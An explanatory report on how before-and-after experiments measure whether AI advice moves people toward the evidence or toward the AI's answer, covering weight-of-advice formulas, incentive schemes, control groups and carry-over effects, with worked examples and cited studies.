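# Does AI advice move people toward the evidence or toward the AI's answer? How before-and-after experiments measure it

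## What is being measured, and why it is hard

People now make many decisions with advice from AI. A radiologist might read a scan alongside a program's reading of it, and someone with several debts might ask a chatbot which to pay off first. To study how such advice affects human judgment, psychologists, economists and computer scientists usually ask a person a question, show them the advice, and ask again. The two answers show whether the person's response changed, but not why. The person may have learned something relevant to the question, or may have adopted the AI's answer simply because the AI gave it.

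Suppose someone estimates that 40% of a country's electricity comes from hydropower (the initial judgment). An AI tool gives an estimate of 60%, and the person revises theirs to 55% (the final judgment). They have moved three quarters of the way to the advice, a share researchers call the weight of advice. The same revision brings them closer to the truth if the official figure is 58%, but further from it if the figure is 42%.

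| Correct answer | Error of the initial judgment (40) | Error of the advice (60) | Error of the final judgment (55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 18 | 2 | 3 |
| 50 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 42 | 2 | 18 | 13 |

In the middle row, the tool is as wrong as the person, and moving toward it still halves the person's error. The change helped if the true value was above 47.5, the midpoint of the person's two judgments, and did harm if it was below.

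When the AI's advice is correct, people who move toward it also move toward the correct answer, so someone who weighs the evidence carefully may give the same answers as someone who simply copies the AI. To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs cases in which the advice differs from the correct answer or from what the available evidence supports.

Many experiments, often for good reasons, include no cases where moving toward the advice means moving away from the truth. In *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), 202 people saw a photograph of a person and estimated that person's weight before and after seeing an estimate of 163 pounds. Some participants read that the figure came from an algorithm, others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. The "algorithm" group moved 45% of the way toward it on average, and the other group 30%. Everyone saw the same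 number, so the design isolates the effect of the label, which is what the researchers wanted to know. But the true weight was 164 pounds, so for practically everyone a step toward the estimate was also a step toward the truth. The result therefore cannot show whether the people who relied on the algorithm would have noticed a bad estimate.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, also kept the advice sound throughout. Their 455 participants made personal-finance choices using explanations the researchers had generated with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. When the tool advised on every decision, people who rated their own financial skill highly switched to the recommended option 38.2% of the time, compared with 73.4% for everyone else. Each problem had two good options, and participants who had already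 picked one saw a recommendation for the other. Switching then brought them closer to the tool's answer but not to a better one, so the lower figure isn't necessarily a sign of stubbornness. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, and they were studying willingness to accept advice, but the percentages would be misleading as a measure of sound judgment.

A high final score does not show that a person weighed the evidence. If a tool is right on 90 questions out of 100, a person who copies every answer also scores 90. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, objects that people who always follow a very accurate system perform well but are only complying with it. The accuracy of the final decision was still among the most common measures in the review, used in 16 of the 22 experiments.

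Cases where the person and the tool already agree are uninformative for a related reason. If the person had started at 60 and the tool had also given 60, a final judgment of 60 would reveal nothing about the tool's influence. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person ends up with the tool's recommendation, given that it differs from the person's own, so reliance is undefined where the two match. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) likewise treats such cases as invalid for measuring reliance. Informative cases are therefore scarce, and they get scarcer as tools improve. A tool that is right 95 times in 100 makes only five errors per hundred questions, and on some of those the person will have made the same mistake.

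### What "evidence" can mean

Evidence and truth are different, though this report has so far used the truth in place of the evidence. A researcher who asks whether people follow the evidence may mean the correct answer, the information a person already has, or the information the tool supplies.

The correct answer, or ground truth, is the easiest standard to work with because the experimenter can look it up. Participants can't, so they can reason well from everything available to them and still miss it. For example, every general fact about a country's dams may point to a hydropower figure of 58, but the true figure may be 42 because the year in question was unusually dry. Scoring against the ground truth grades results, which depend partly on luck, and the luck averages out only over many questions.

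The information a person already holds is much harder to measure. An initial judgment of 40 might come from an energy engineer or from someone guessing. If both then move to 55, the engineer has set aside a good deal of knowledge and the guesser almost none. Not knowing what people already know also makes it harder to calculate how well they could have done. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) points out that a ceiling calculated from the recorded facts of a case holds only if people know nothing beyond those facts, and a doctor who has spoken to the patient usually knows more. One check is to test whether people's own decisions help predict the correct answer once the other information is in the calculation. In the data analysed in that paper, people's decisions did add some predictive information beyond the tool's explanations.

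An AI tool can supply facts, explanations and a recommendation. Guo and colleagues separate these in their model, where the correct answer determines the score and the decision-maker sees the facts of the case, their own prediction and the tool's recommendation. An explanation doesn't help an ideal reasoner in this model, because it only restates, with some loss, facts and a recommendation the reasoner already has. This holds when the tool works from the same case file as the person, but a chatbot may add new facts, such as a dam the person had never heard of. Explanations can also point out things that real readers overlook, though whether readers can check the point seems to matter a great deal. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) cites earlier work in which people's ability to verify a claim for themselves was the better predictor of reliance.

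Experimenters can also separate movement toward the evidence from movement toward the AI's answer by showing people evidence that doesn't match the answer. Suppose the tool estimates 60% and lists power stations below the estimate, but those stations supply only 45% of the country's electricity. A person who works from the list ends up near 45%, and a person who accepts the estimate ends up near 60%. Experimenters can tell which one a person used without knowing the correct answer.

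Someone who moves to 60 has not necessarily ignored the evidence. If the tool has usually come close on questions of this kind, its figure is evidence about the answer even without reasons, much like a reading from a reliable thermometer. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of such a signal as the amount by which it could reduce a person's expected loss if the person used it in the best possible way. How far to move depends on how accurate the person and the tool have each been. In *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, Bednarik and Schultze (2015) calculate that an adviser whose squared errors average a third of the person's own deserves 75% of the weight, provided the two err independently. Here, that means moving from 40 to 55. The person in the example may therefore have made the right adjustment and still ended up further from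 the true figure of 42.

Philosophers disagree about how far this reasoning goes. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out what is usually called the track-record argument. If an adviser reliably does better than you, you should put its verdict in place of your own reasons, since mixing your reasons back in risks making the answer worse. Lange rejects the conclusion. An AI system may have failed to consider something the person knows, it gives few outward signs of going wrong, and a person who drops their own reasons in favour of an unexplained output has nothing left to check it with. On Lange's view the output is one reason among the person's others. By default it should carry a lot of weight, but the person should hold back when

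- the question lies outside the domain in which the tool has proved itself;
- there are signs of bias or repeated error;
- a comparably reliable authority disagrees;
- the person has a reason that the tool plausibly did not consider.

The last condition is the awkward one for measurement, because a refusal to move may rest on knowledge that the experimenter never recorded.

Experimenters have often avoided these difficulties by defining appropriate reliance as following the tool when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Guo and colleagues object that people cannot see whether the tool is right in a given case and can only judge how likely it is to be. Under the usual definition, someone who sensibly follows a tool that is right nine times in ten counts as over-relying whenever the tool is wrong.

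The opposite failure, giving the AI's advice too little weight, is at least as easy to find. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) scores decisions on a scale from 0%, for using no information about the case, to 100%, for using all the information available. The AI's predictions scored about 65%, people deciding alone about 15%, and people who could see the AI's predictions about 30%. That last group would have more than doubled its score by copying the AI every time. Experimenters who checked only for blind copying would have missed the larger loss from underusing the AI.

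### The judge-advisor system

The before-and-after procedure comes from older research on how people take advice from one another. This research uses the judge-advisor system, in which an adviser offers an opinion and a judge alone makes the decision. Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced the system in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, explains the gap they saw in earlier work. Research on group decisions dealt mostly with equals who reach a verdict together, and research on individual decisions left other people out, so neither fitted a manager with a staff (a situation Brehmer and Hagafors had written about in 1986) or a patient with a doctor. In the usual procedure, the judge forms an initial judgment without outside influence, receives the advice, and may then revise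 the judgment.

In many of these experiments, Treffenstädt notes, the adviser was just a series of computer-generated numbers, or estimates that participants had given in an earlier experiment. Sniezek and two colleagues complained in 2004 that such an adviser can neither react to the judge nor try to influence the judge. Although this is a serious gap for studying human relationships, it made the procedure easy to adapt to studying AI advice. Making up the numbers also lets experimenters decide whether the advice is right.

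Researchers were already studying advice from machines and formulas in the 1990s. In 1995, Lim and O'Connor found that people gave too little weight to statistical forecasts that were better than their own, even when they learned the outcomes. By contrast, Dijkstra and two colleagues reported in 1998 that people agreed more with an argument about a logic problem when it was labelled "expert system" than when the same argument was labelled "human". Meanwhile, research on human advice grew. Bonaccio and Dalal reviewed it in *Advice taking and decision-making* (2006), and Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues counted 143 further studies between 2006 and 2020 in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, including laboratory experiments and observations inside organisations.

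Studies that put an AI system in the adviser's place surged around 2020, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025). Most used programs that output a single label, which suits the before-and-after procedure well. That procedure was standard by the time of Raees and Papangelis's review, in which 20 of 22 experiments asked for a judgment both before and after the advice. Seven of the 22 simulated the AI, so researchers still use prepared answers in place of a real AI. In a recent version, *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction about them and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's prediction with a plain-language explanation. To prove they had read it, they had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted, and then they predicted again.

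The procedure works only for tools that give advice. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024), a review of this literature, excludes systems that act on their own unless a human overrides them. People don't have to form a judgment before such a system acts, so there may be no initial judgment to compare.

Studies of human advice kept finding that people moved too little. They went about a third of the way toward another person's estimate, when, as Logg and colleagues note, going halfway would generally have served them better. The concern in much of the writing on AI is that people move too much. The judge-advisor system can measure both errors, which is a good reason to keep it, but it requires the person to decide before seeing the AI's advice, and a chatbot conversation may never include that step. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a chatbot's influence builds up over many turns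 and affects how a question is framed as well as how it is answered. A single reply can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next. People also ask chatbots about careers and relationships, where there is no known correct answer to check against. For such questions, Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging the advice by its results, such as whether the person reached their goal, even if that means waiting days or weeks. By then, many things besides the conversation may have affected the result.

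## Asking for a judgment before and after the advice

When researchers also pay for accuracy, the before-and-after procedure has five steps. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, ran the whole procedure with 377 people in the United States, who each judged 160 photographs of faces. (DGP stands for data-generating process, meaning here whatever produces the AI's advice.) It worked like this:

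1. The participant looked at a photograph of someone who was either over or under 21 at the time.
2. The participant gave an initial judgment, the probability that the person was over 21, by moving a slider between 0% and 100%.
3. A message from an "AI Assistant" appeared, reading either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21".
4. The participant gave a final judgment. The message had reminded them that they could change their answer but did not have to.
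5. After the last photograph, a computer picked one of the participant's 320 judgments at random, and the accuracy of that judgment set their chance of winning a $6 bonus.

The advice came from an age-guessing model that Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool published in 2018, which judged 76% of the photographs correctly. Participants' judgments fell on the correct side of 50% in 61.8% of rounds before the advice and in 66.2% after it. Some of this 4.4-point gain may have come from having a second try at each photograph, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the advice because nobody got a second try without advice.

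Small choices in these steps affect the data. Kovach and colleagues gave their slider no starting position, in case a preset value pulled people toward it. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs, with every slider starting at 0% and every yes-or-no question at "no". Only about 7% of the findings were present, so the default was usually right, and an initial judgment of 0% could be a considered opinion or an untouched slider. A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show when someone sticks to "yes" but becomes much less sure of it, so *More Isn't Always Better* recorded confidence on a seven-point scale both times as well.

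### Paying for either judgment

If researchers pay only for the final judgment, participants have little reason to work on the initial one. On the hydropower question, for example, someone who would say 50% after a minute's thought might enter 40% because that answer doesn't affect their pay. They then see the tool's answer of 60%, think about the question for the first time, and settle on 55%. They appear to have moved three quarters of the way to the advice. Had they thought about it at the start, they would have moved from 50% to 55%, or half of the way. The advice also looks more useful than it was, because the initial judgment was worse than the person could have managed.

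Paying for both judgments creates a different problem, because people can hedge. A participant torn between their own answer and the tool's can give their own first and the tool's second, and be sure of some money. The usual solution is to pay for only one judgment, chosen at random afterwards with equal odds. Participants then have reason to put full effort into both, and they gain nothing by splitting their answers. Kovach and colleagues repeated this rule in the message that gave the advice.

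Kovach and colleagues also needed a bonus that rewarded honest probabilities, so they used the binarized scoring rule, which Hossain and Okui proposed in 2013. In its usual form, a person who reports the probability r wins the prize with probability 1 − (r − x)², where x is 1 if the person in the photograph was over 21 and 0 if not. Suppose a participant believes the chance is 70%. Reporting 70% gives them a 79% chance of the prize, reporting 50% gives 75%, and reporting 100% gives 70%. In general, if q is the person's real belief, the expected chance of winning changes with r at the rate 2(q − r), so it peaks when r equals q. The size of the prize is fixed, so people with the same belief should give the same report whatever their attitude to risk. An earlier experiment by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson found that detailed information about the rule could make reports less truthful, so Kovach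 and colleagues told people only that honest answers gave them the best chance of the bonus.

### Designs without an immediate second answer

Some researchers show the advice from the start. Raees and Papangelis found this set-up in four of the 22 experiments they reviewed. It resembles how many people get AI advice in practice, but without an initial judgment, researchers can't count how often people switched answers. A participant who agrees with the tool may have reached the same answer alone.

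Other studies compare separate groups, one with the tool and one without. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could decline to answer, and did so 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Comparing groups avoids the problems of asking twice, and random assignment makes the difference a fair estimate of the average effect. But researchers can't tell which of the people who answered with the tool would have said "I don't know" without it, or how far any one of them moved.

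Separate groups also require more participants, because people differ so much from one another that small effects are hard to detect. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) calculate in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* that detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation with the usual reliability takes about 1,000 people if each answers once, and between 200 and 600 if each answers before and after. That difference matters a lot when the participants are doctors. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, judged separate groups impractical for their study of 227 radiologists, who read chest X-rays with and without predictions from CheXpert, a 2019 image model.

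Agarwal and colleagues used three designs instead. Most of the radiologists read some patients' X-rays with the AI and others without it, never seeing the same patient twice. This gives an average effect at a reasonable cost, but no radiologist judges the same case both with and without the AI. A smaller group read each of 60 patients four times, with and without the AI's predictions and the patient's clinical history. They waited at least two weeks between readings of the same patient so they could forget the earlier one, a gap called a washout. The washout seems to have worked, since radiologists' answers shifted toward the AI's prediction when it was on the screen but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

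Repeating cases after a gap also has drawbacks. Seventeen of the 68 people who enrolled in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) did not come back after its 28-day washout, and those who return may differ from those who don't. Because the two readings happen on different days, any difference between them includes the reader's ordinary inconsistency, and researchers never see the person respond to the advice. The order of the readings can also still affect the results. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), radiologists read 100 cases twice within a week, always without the AI first, because the researchers thought readers might otherwise remember its predictions. That was a sensible precaution, but it means that any benefit of seeing a case again is counted as a benefit of the AI.

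### What changes on a second try

People's answers vary by chance. Someone who says 40% today might say 46% tomorrow without having learned anything about dams. According to PPC Land's trade-press report *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23 flip rate*, roughly a quarter of people answer the same survey question inconsistently, however good the question.

This variation does little harm to an average over all answers, but it does more when researchers pick out the answers that look wrong. An unusually bad answer is probably bad partly through bad luck, so the next attempt will tend to be closer to the person's normal standard. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it can affect studies of reliance because they usually count only the cases in which the person disagreed with the tool. Suppose someone gets 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right and misses the rest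 through random slips, while the tool gets all 100 right. They disagree on the 20 questions the person missed. If the person answered those 20 again without remembering their first answers or considering the tool's, they would get about 16 right, and would seem to have switched to the tool's answer 80% of the time. Real people remember what they said a few seconds ago and mostly repeat it, so the distortion is normally much smaller.

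Chance variation in the judgments made without AI can also mislead researchers about who benefits. If a radiologist has a bad day without the AI, the same poor readings lower their measured skill and raise their measured improvement, so the weakest readers seem to gain most even from a useless tool. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) addresses this problem in a reanalysis of Agarwal and colleagues' data on radiologists by measuring each radiologist's skill, for any given patient, only on the other patients. Among radiologists whose confidence matched their accuracy equally well, those one standard deviation less accurate still gained about 0.7 percentage points more from the AI. The average gain was 0.5 points.

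People make the final judgment after a longer look at the case, and the extra thinking time alone could change their answer. In the face experiment this can't have mattered much, since the median participant made the initial judgment in 4 seconds and had finished the round by 7. But a radiologist going back to an X-ray might well spot something new. In the third design that Agarwal and colleagues used, radiologists read fifty patients' X-rays without the AI and then with it. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of a second reading in those data alone, and they relied on their other two designs to rule out learning effects.

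The remedy for both chance errors and extra time is a control group that answers twice without advice. Suppose everyone starts at 40 and the tool's estimate is 60:

| Group | Average initial judgment | Average final judgment | Movement toward 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the advice between the two judgments | 40 | 48 | 8 |
| Answers twice, sees no advice | 40 | 43 | 3 |
| Effect of the advice | | | 5 |

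People in the control group can move toward the AI's estimate without seeing it, because second thoughts tend to bring people nearer the truth, and a fairly accurate tool's estimate is also near the truth. Without the control group, a researcher would conclude that the advice moved people 40% of the way to the AI's estimate (8 points out of 20), when it moved them only 25% of the way. Researchers can also subtract the control group's change when they measure accuracy and switch rates. For a fair comparison, the control group needs the same pause and the same invitation to reconsider, because merely repeating the question might suggest to people that they got it wrong.

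The 5 points are a net effect, so they don't prove that each advised person moved 3 points by rethinking and another 5 because of the tool. Some people may stop thinking once they see an answer, in which case the advice replaced the 3 points of rethinking and produced all 8.

### Commitment to a stated answer

The control group can't correct for people's reluctance to abandon an answer once they have put it on record, which may make them respond less to the advice than if nobody had asked them first. Fogliato and colleagues gave some veterinary radiologists the AI's findings from the start and others only after a provisional diagnosis. The second group rarely revised a diagnosis when the AI's findings differed from it, although the AI was more accurate than the radiologists. Their employer, the pet-care company Mars, was considering the AI for use. As one possible reason for the few revisions,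 the researchers cite earlier work that found people regret decisions more when they have reversed them, even when the reversal led to a better outcome.

Political scientists have tested whether asking first changes the effect an experiment measures. Clifford and colleagues ran six survey experiments and found no significant difference, and many researchers took this as justification for asking twice. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) repeated the test with 13,163 American adults from three survey panels. Each person took part in six experiments, answering once in two of them, chosen at random, and twice in the other four.

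One experiment told some people that foreign aid takes up about 1% of the federal budget. On Prolific, one of the panels, this raised support for foreign aid by 0.111 on a scale from 0 to 1 among people who gave their opinion only afterwards, and by 0.068 among those who had also given it beforehand. Across all six experiments and all three panels, effects were about 20% smaller when people had answered beforehand, with an uncertainty range of roughly 12% to 29%.

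The foreign-aid experiment had a comparison group that answered twice without receiving the fact, much like the control group in the table above, and the effect still shrank. So subtracting the movement of unadvised people removes drift but not the effect of people's commitment to their first answers. If the same 20% shrinkage applied to the hydropower example, the 5 points would understate an effect of a little over 6. That figure is only an illustration, because opinions on foreign aid have no correct answer and participants weren't paid for accuracy. People may be less attached to a guess about electricity, or more attached to a diagnosis.

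It isn't clear why the effects shrank. Putting more questions between the two answers did not reduce the shrinkage and, if anything, slightly increased it. The effects shrank by about 54% among people who correctly reported whether their answer had changed, and by about 2% among those who reported incorrectly. This fits the idea that people resist changing an answer they remember. But Jordan and colleagues warn that the fact itself changed how many people reported correctly, so the two groups may not be comparable.

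Some evidence points the other way. *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments* tested whether people cling to their first answer or take a second question as an invitation to revise it. In its two survey experiments, effects were larger when people answered twice. Jordan and colleagues also had one such result, on support for opening an addiction clinic, where asking twice made the effect 76.5% larger on one of the panels. On balance their much bigger study is the better guide, but a researcher can't assume a fixed correction for asking twice.

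Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking twice in most cases, because it cut the standard error, the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty, by about half. A steady estimate that is slightly too small will usually be closer to the truth than a noisy one that is right on average. In a later version of the paper, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, they recommend it in "many" cases rather than "most". Diaz and Rossiter, in *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design*, point out that the gain in precision becomes uncertain if asking beforehand leaves the researcher with fewer participants.

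An AI study can check for commitment to a first judgment by adding a group that sees the advice from the start and comparing its answers with the other participants' final judgments. But showing advice earlier may also have other effects. *First Impressions* (2026), for example, suggests that AI summaries of product reviews sway people more when they come before the reviews.

### Guessing what the experimenter wants

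People who see an AI's answer and are immediately asked the same question again can guess what the experiment is about. They may change their answer a little to be obliging, or stick to it to look independent. Researchers call these demand effects. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes a 2019 study in which Mummolo and Peterson gave survey participants varying amounts of information about what the researchers hoped to find, and concluded that this made little difference to the results. That is reassuring, but a pop-up containing an answer is a much stronger hint than most surveys give.

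A control group that answers twice without advice can't show how often people follow advice to please the researcher. Paying participants for accuracy helps more, because pleasing the researcher can then cost them money. In the experiments on saying "I don't know", participants with money at stake were more likely to override the AI, and their accuracy improved. Some of the agreement among participants without money at stake must therefore have come from politeness or lack of effort.

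### Carry-over from one case to the next

Experiments usually contain many cases, and people's experience of the early ones affects how they treat the later ones. A few good recommendations may make them trust the tool, and an obvious mistake may put them off. Kovach and colleagues showed the photographs in random order so that these effects would not favour any particular photograph. They found that how far people moved did not change over the 160 rounds. People seemed to move a little less in the round after the AI had contradicted one of their firm opinions without persuading them, but the link was close to zero after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

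Carry-over is a bigger worry when people work with the tool in one session and without it in another. Normally, half of the participants start with the tool and half without, and the researcher averages over the two orders. Liu and Zhang (2026) show in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* that this average equals τ + δ/2, where τ is the true effect and δ is the difference between the average carry-over in the two orders. Carry-over therefore doesn't distort the result if it is equal in both orders, but otherwise it shifts the result by half of the difference.

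Suppose a tool adds 6 points to people's accuracy, and those who start with it pick up a habit that still adds 2 points when they work alone. Those who start without it carry nothing over. In the first session, the two groups differ by 6 points. After the groups swap, they differ by only 4, because the people now working alone keep the 2 points from the habit. Averaging the two sessions gives an effect of 5 points instead of 6.

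Researchers often run a statistical test for carry-over and average the two sessions if they find none. Liu and Zhang show that this test is a poor safeguard. They took answers from about 450 people who had seen two wordings of a question about government spending. The change in wording shifted answers by 0.28 on a three-point scale. When they added an artificial carry-over of 0.20 to one of the two orders, the test failed to detect it. They advise researchers to use their knowledge of the subject to argue that carry-over should be equal in both orders, and to report how unequal it would have to be to overturn the conclusion. Many of the published results they checked would still hold.

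Carry-over can also be the thing a researcher wants to study. Kjetil Veen Rønning of the University of Stavanger designed a trial to find out whether good advice makes people more willing to follow bad advice later. The plan is in the AEA RCT Registry's *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment* (2026), an entry in the American Economic Association's register of trials. The participants are people with at least a year of leadership experience, and each works through three business problems in a fixed order:

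- In the first, they value a warehouse. The seller mentions $5.2 million, but comparable sales point to $4.44 million.
- In the second, they estimate the chance that a job candidate is "elite". Only 1% of candidates are, and the test the candidate passed also passes 5% of the others, so the answer is about 16%.
- In the third, they decide what to do with a project that has already cost $90 million. It needs $10 million more to launch, and a competitor has a better and cheaper product.

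On each of the three problems, the treatment group gives an initial judgment, sees AI advice and may then revise. The advice is sound on the first two problems and bad on the third, where it recommends a full launch because so much money has already been spent. The control group does the first two problems alone and sees AI advice only on the third. All the messages are written in advance, with no live model, and the bad advice has much the same layout as the good advice, including a line headed "Bias risk".

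The main measure is how far people move toward or away from the bad recommendation on a three-option scale. Rønning counts everyone, including people who had already chosen the full launch and so could not move toward it. The treatment group's initial judgments on the third problem may already reflect what they learned from the AI on the first two, so excluding people based on those judgments could make the groups differ for reasons other than chance.

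There are no results yet. The entry, last updated on 6 November 2026, marks the trial as completed but lists no paper or public data. Rønning hoped to recruit at least 200 eligible leaders but got 102, even after extending the deadline, with 53 in the treatment group and 49 in the control group. By the usual formula, a trial of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.55 standard deviations or more, so finding no effect would be weak evidence that there is none, a limitation noted in the registration.

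Even a clear difference between the groups could come from trust in the advice or from practice at revising. By the third problem, the treatment group has seen good advice twice and has also practiced revising its answers twice, while the control group has done neither. Rønning therefore describes the comparison as a test of earlier exposure to helpful advice within this procedure, not of trust alone. A third group that answered the first two problems twice without advice would show how much of the difference comes from practice.

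## Measuring how far people move toward the tool

Once researchers have an initial and a final judgment, they need a number for the movement between them. The usual choice is the weight of advice, which Harvey and Fischer introduced in 1997:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

For the person in the hydropower example, the weight is 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person kept their initial judgment, and 1 means they adopted the advice exactly. Dividing by the distance lets researchers compare people who started far from the tool with people who started close to it, but the weight becomes unreliable when the distance is very small.

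### When the person and the tool start close together

Suppose someone's initial judgment is 58 and the tool's estimate is 60.

| Final judgment | Calculation | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 1 / 2 | 0.5 |
| 63 | 5 / 2 | 2.5 |
| 56 | −2 / 2 | −1 |

If the person had started at 60, the weight would be undefined because the formula would divide by zero. The middle row is a problem for averages because someone who moves 5 points from 40 toward advice of 60 scores 0.25, while someone who moves the same 5 points from 58 scores 2.5. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) warns that the ratio can be unstable when the advice is close to the initial judgment.

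A weight above 1 may come from a slip of the slider or a second look at the question, but it can also come from good reasoning. Suppose half the people in a set of photographs are over 21. A participant puts the chance for one photograph at 65%, and a tool that relies on different clues puts it at 70%. If both estimates are trustworthy, combining them gives about 81%, because two independent pieces of evidence justify more confidence than either one alone. A participant who then moves from 65% to 81% has a weight of advice above 3.

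Studies handle these scores differently. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) excludes cases where the person and the AI started less than 0.15 apart on the study's scale. It describes people with weights below 0 as "contradicting" the AI and people with weights above 1 as "overshooting" it. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) limits weights to between -5 and 5, to allow for people whose final confidence is higher than the advice's.

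The most common solution is trimming, which counts every weight above 1 as 1 and every weight below 0 as 0. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, trimmed 3% of the responses in a study of general practitioners and left out another 7% in which the doctor's first answer equalled the advice. Trimming so few responses can't have changed the average much, but it can distort the average more when answers are noisy. For example, a person might ignore the tool completely, start 2 points away from its answer each time, and give a second answer that is 1 point closer half the time and 1 point further away the other half. The weights are 0.5 and −0.5, which correctly average 0. Trimming changes the −0.5 to 0, so the average becomes 0.25 even though the tool had no influence.

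Another solution is a normalised formula that always gives a result between 0 and 1, which Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, applied to pathologists' estimates:

|final − initial| / (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

This formula gives the ordinary weight when the final judgment lies between the initial judgment and the advice. Outside that range it can mislead. The person who moved from 58 to 56, away from advice of 60, scores 2/(4 + 2), or 0.33, the same as someone who moved a third of the way toward the advice. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that the formula loses the direction of the change. A person who started at 60, saw advice of 60 and then moved to 65 scores 0.5, even though the advice matched their initial judgment.

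Regression avoids the division altogether. Rearranging the original formula, with w for the weight of advice, gives

final = (1 − w) × initial + w × advice

and researchers can look for the value of w that best predicts the final judgments over many cases. Cases with small gaps then have little influence. In the simplest version, the result is an average of the individual weights in which each case counts in proportion to the square of its gap, so a gap of 20 points counts a hundred times as much as a gap of 2. For the two people who each moved 5 points, one from 40 and one from 58, the plain average weight is 1.38 and the regression gives 0.27.

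Researchers often estimate separate weights for the initial judgment and the advice, without requiring them to add up to 1. Bonaccio and Dalal pointed out in their review that this becomes difficult when the person and the tool work from the same information. The person's and the tool's estimates then rise and fall together, so the regression provides little evidence about which one the final judgment followed. If the two estimates were always equal, every way of dividing the weight between them would fit equally well.

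### Yes-or-no answers

A person can't move halfway from "no" to "yes", so studies of yes-or-no questions usually count answers. The agreement rate is the share of final judgments that match the tool's. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the tool's answer. If "yes" is 1 and "no" is 0, the weight of advice is 1 for a person who switches and 0 for one who doesn't, so the switch rate is the average weight of advice across those disagreements.

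The agreement rate overstates influence because it includes cases where the person already had the tool's answer. Suppose a person working alone gets 80 of 100 questions right, the tool gets 90 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right on about 72 questions and both wrong on about 2, so they agree on about 74 before the person sees any advice.

| What the person does about the 26 disagreements | Agreement rate | Switch rate |
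|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 74% | 0% |
| Switches on half of them | 87% | 50% |
| Always switches | 100% | 100% |

The more accurate the person and the tool are, the more often they agree without any influence. If each were right 95% of the time, they would agree on about 90% of questions. An agreement rate of 90% could therefore mean strong influence in one study and none in another. Numerical estimates have the same problem. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) used the weight of advice partly because a final estimate close to the model's may come from someone who moved a long way or someone who started close to it.

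The switch rate, however, uses only 26 of the 100 questions in the example, and it leaves out people who agreed with the tool at first and then changed to the opposite answer. Studies are much easier to compare when they report both rates and how often people agreed with the tool before seeing its advice.

### Typical values

In the first study to report the weight of advice, Harvey and Fischer asked people to estimate the number of infected cattle in Britain from a map, then showed them advice that supposedly came from other participants. Weights mostly fell between 0.2 and 0.3. The figure of about 0.3 that researchers now quote for human advice often comes from Soll and Larrick (2009), as it does in Rosbach and colleagues' paper. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a later meta-analysis, which pooled 129 datasets and found a higher average of 0.39. The average was 0.48 when participants had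 reason to think the adviser was good and 0.32 when they had reason to think the adviser was poor. The true average may be a little lower, because studies usually count movement away from the advice as zero and some studies with low weights seem to have gone unpublished.

Weights for algorithms vary more. Pálfi and colleagues list two earlier studies in which people gave weights of only 0.25 and 0.28 to algorithms that the researchers had described as good, and a third in which people weighted a forecasting formula about as much as their own estimates.

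Papers on AI advice now cite a figure of 0.54 from a study by Pálfi and colleagues. The study asked 157 general practitioners to read descriptions of 20 imaginary patients and estimate how many of every 100 such patients would have colorectal cancer. The doctors then saw the estimate from QCancer, a risk calculator based on the records of 2.5 million patients in the UK, and typed in a second estimate, even if they were keeping the first. Rosbach and colleagues describe this as AI-assisted risk assessment, but Pálfi and colleagues group QCancer with statistical models and formulas. The 0.54 is therefore weak evidence about how doctors respond to current AI systems.

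The measured movement also depends on how it is calculated. The doctors started an average of 16.5 percentage points from the calculator and moved 10.2 points toward it, which is 62% of the distance. In a regression, each extra point of distance went with another 0.67 points of movement. All of these numbers describe the same doctors, but the 62% and the 0.67 give more weight to cases in which doctor and calculator were far apart.

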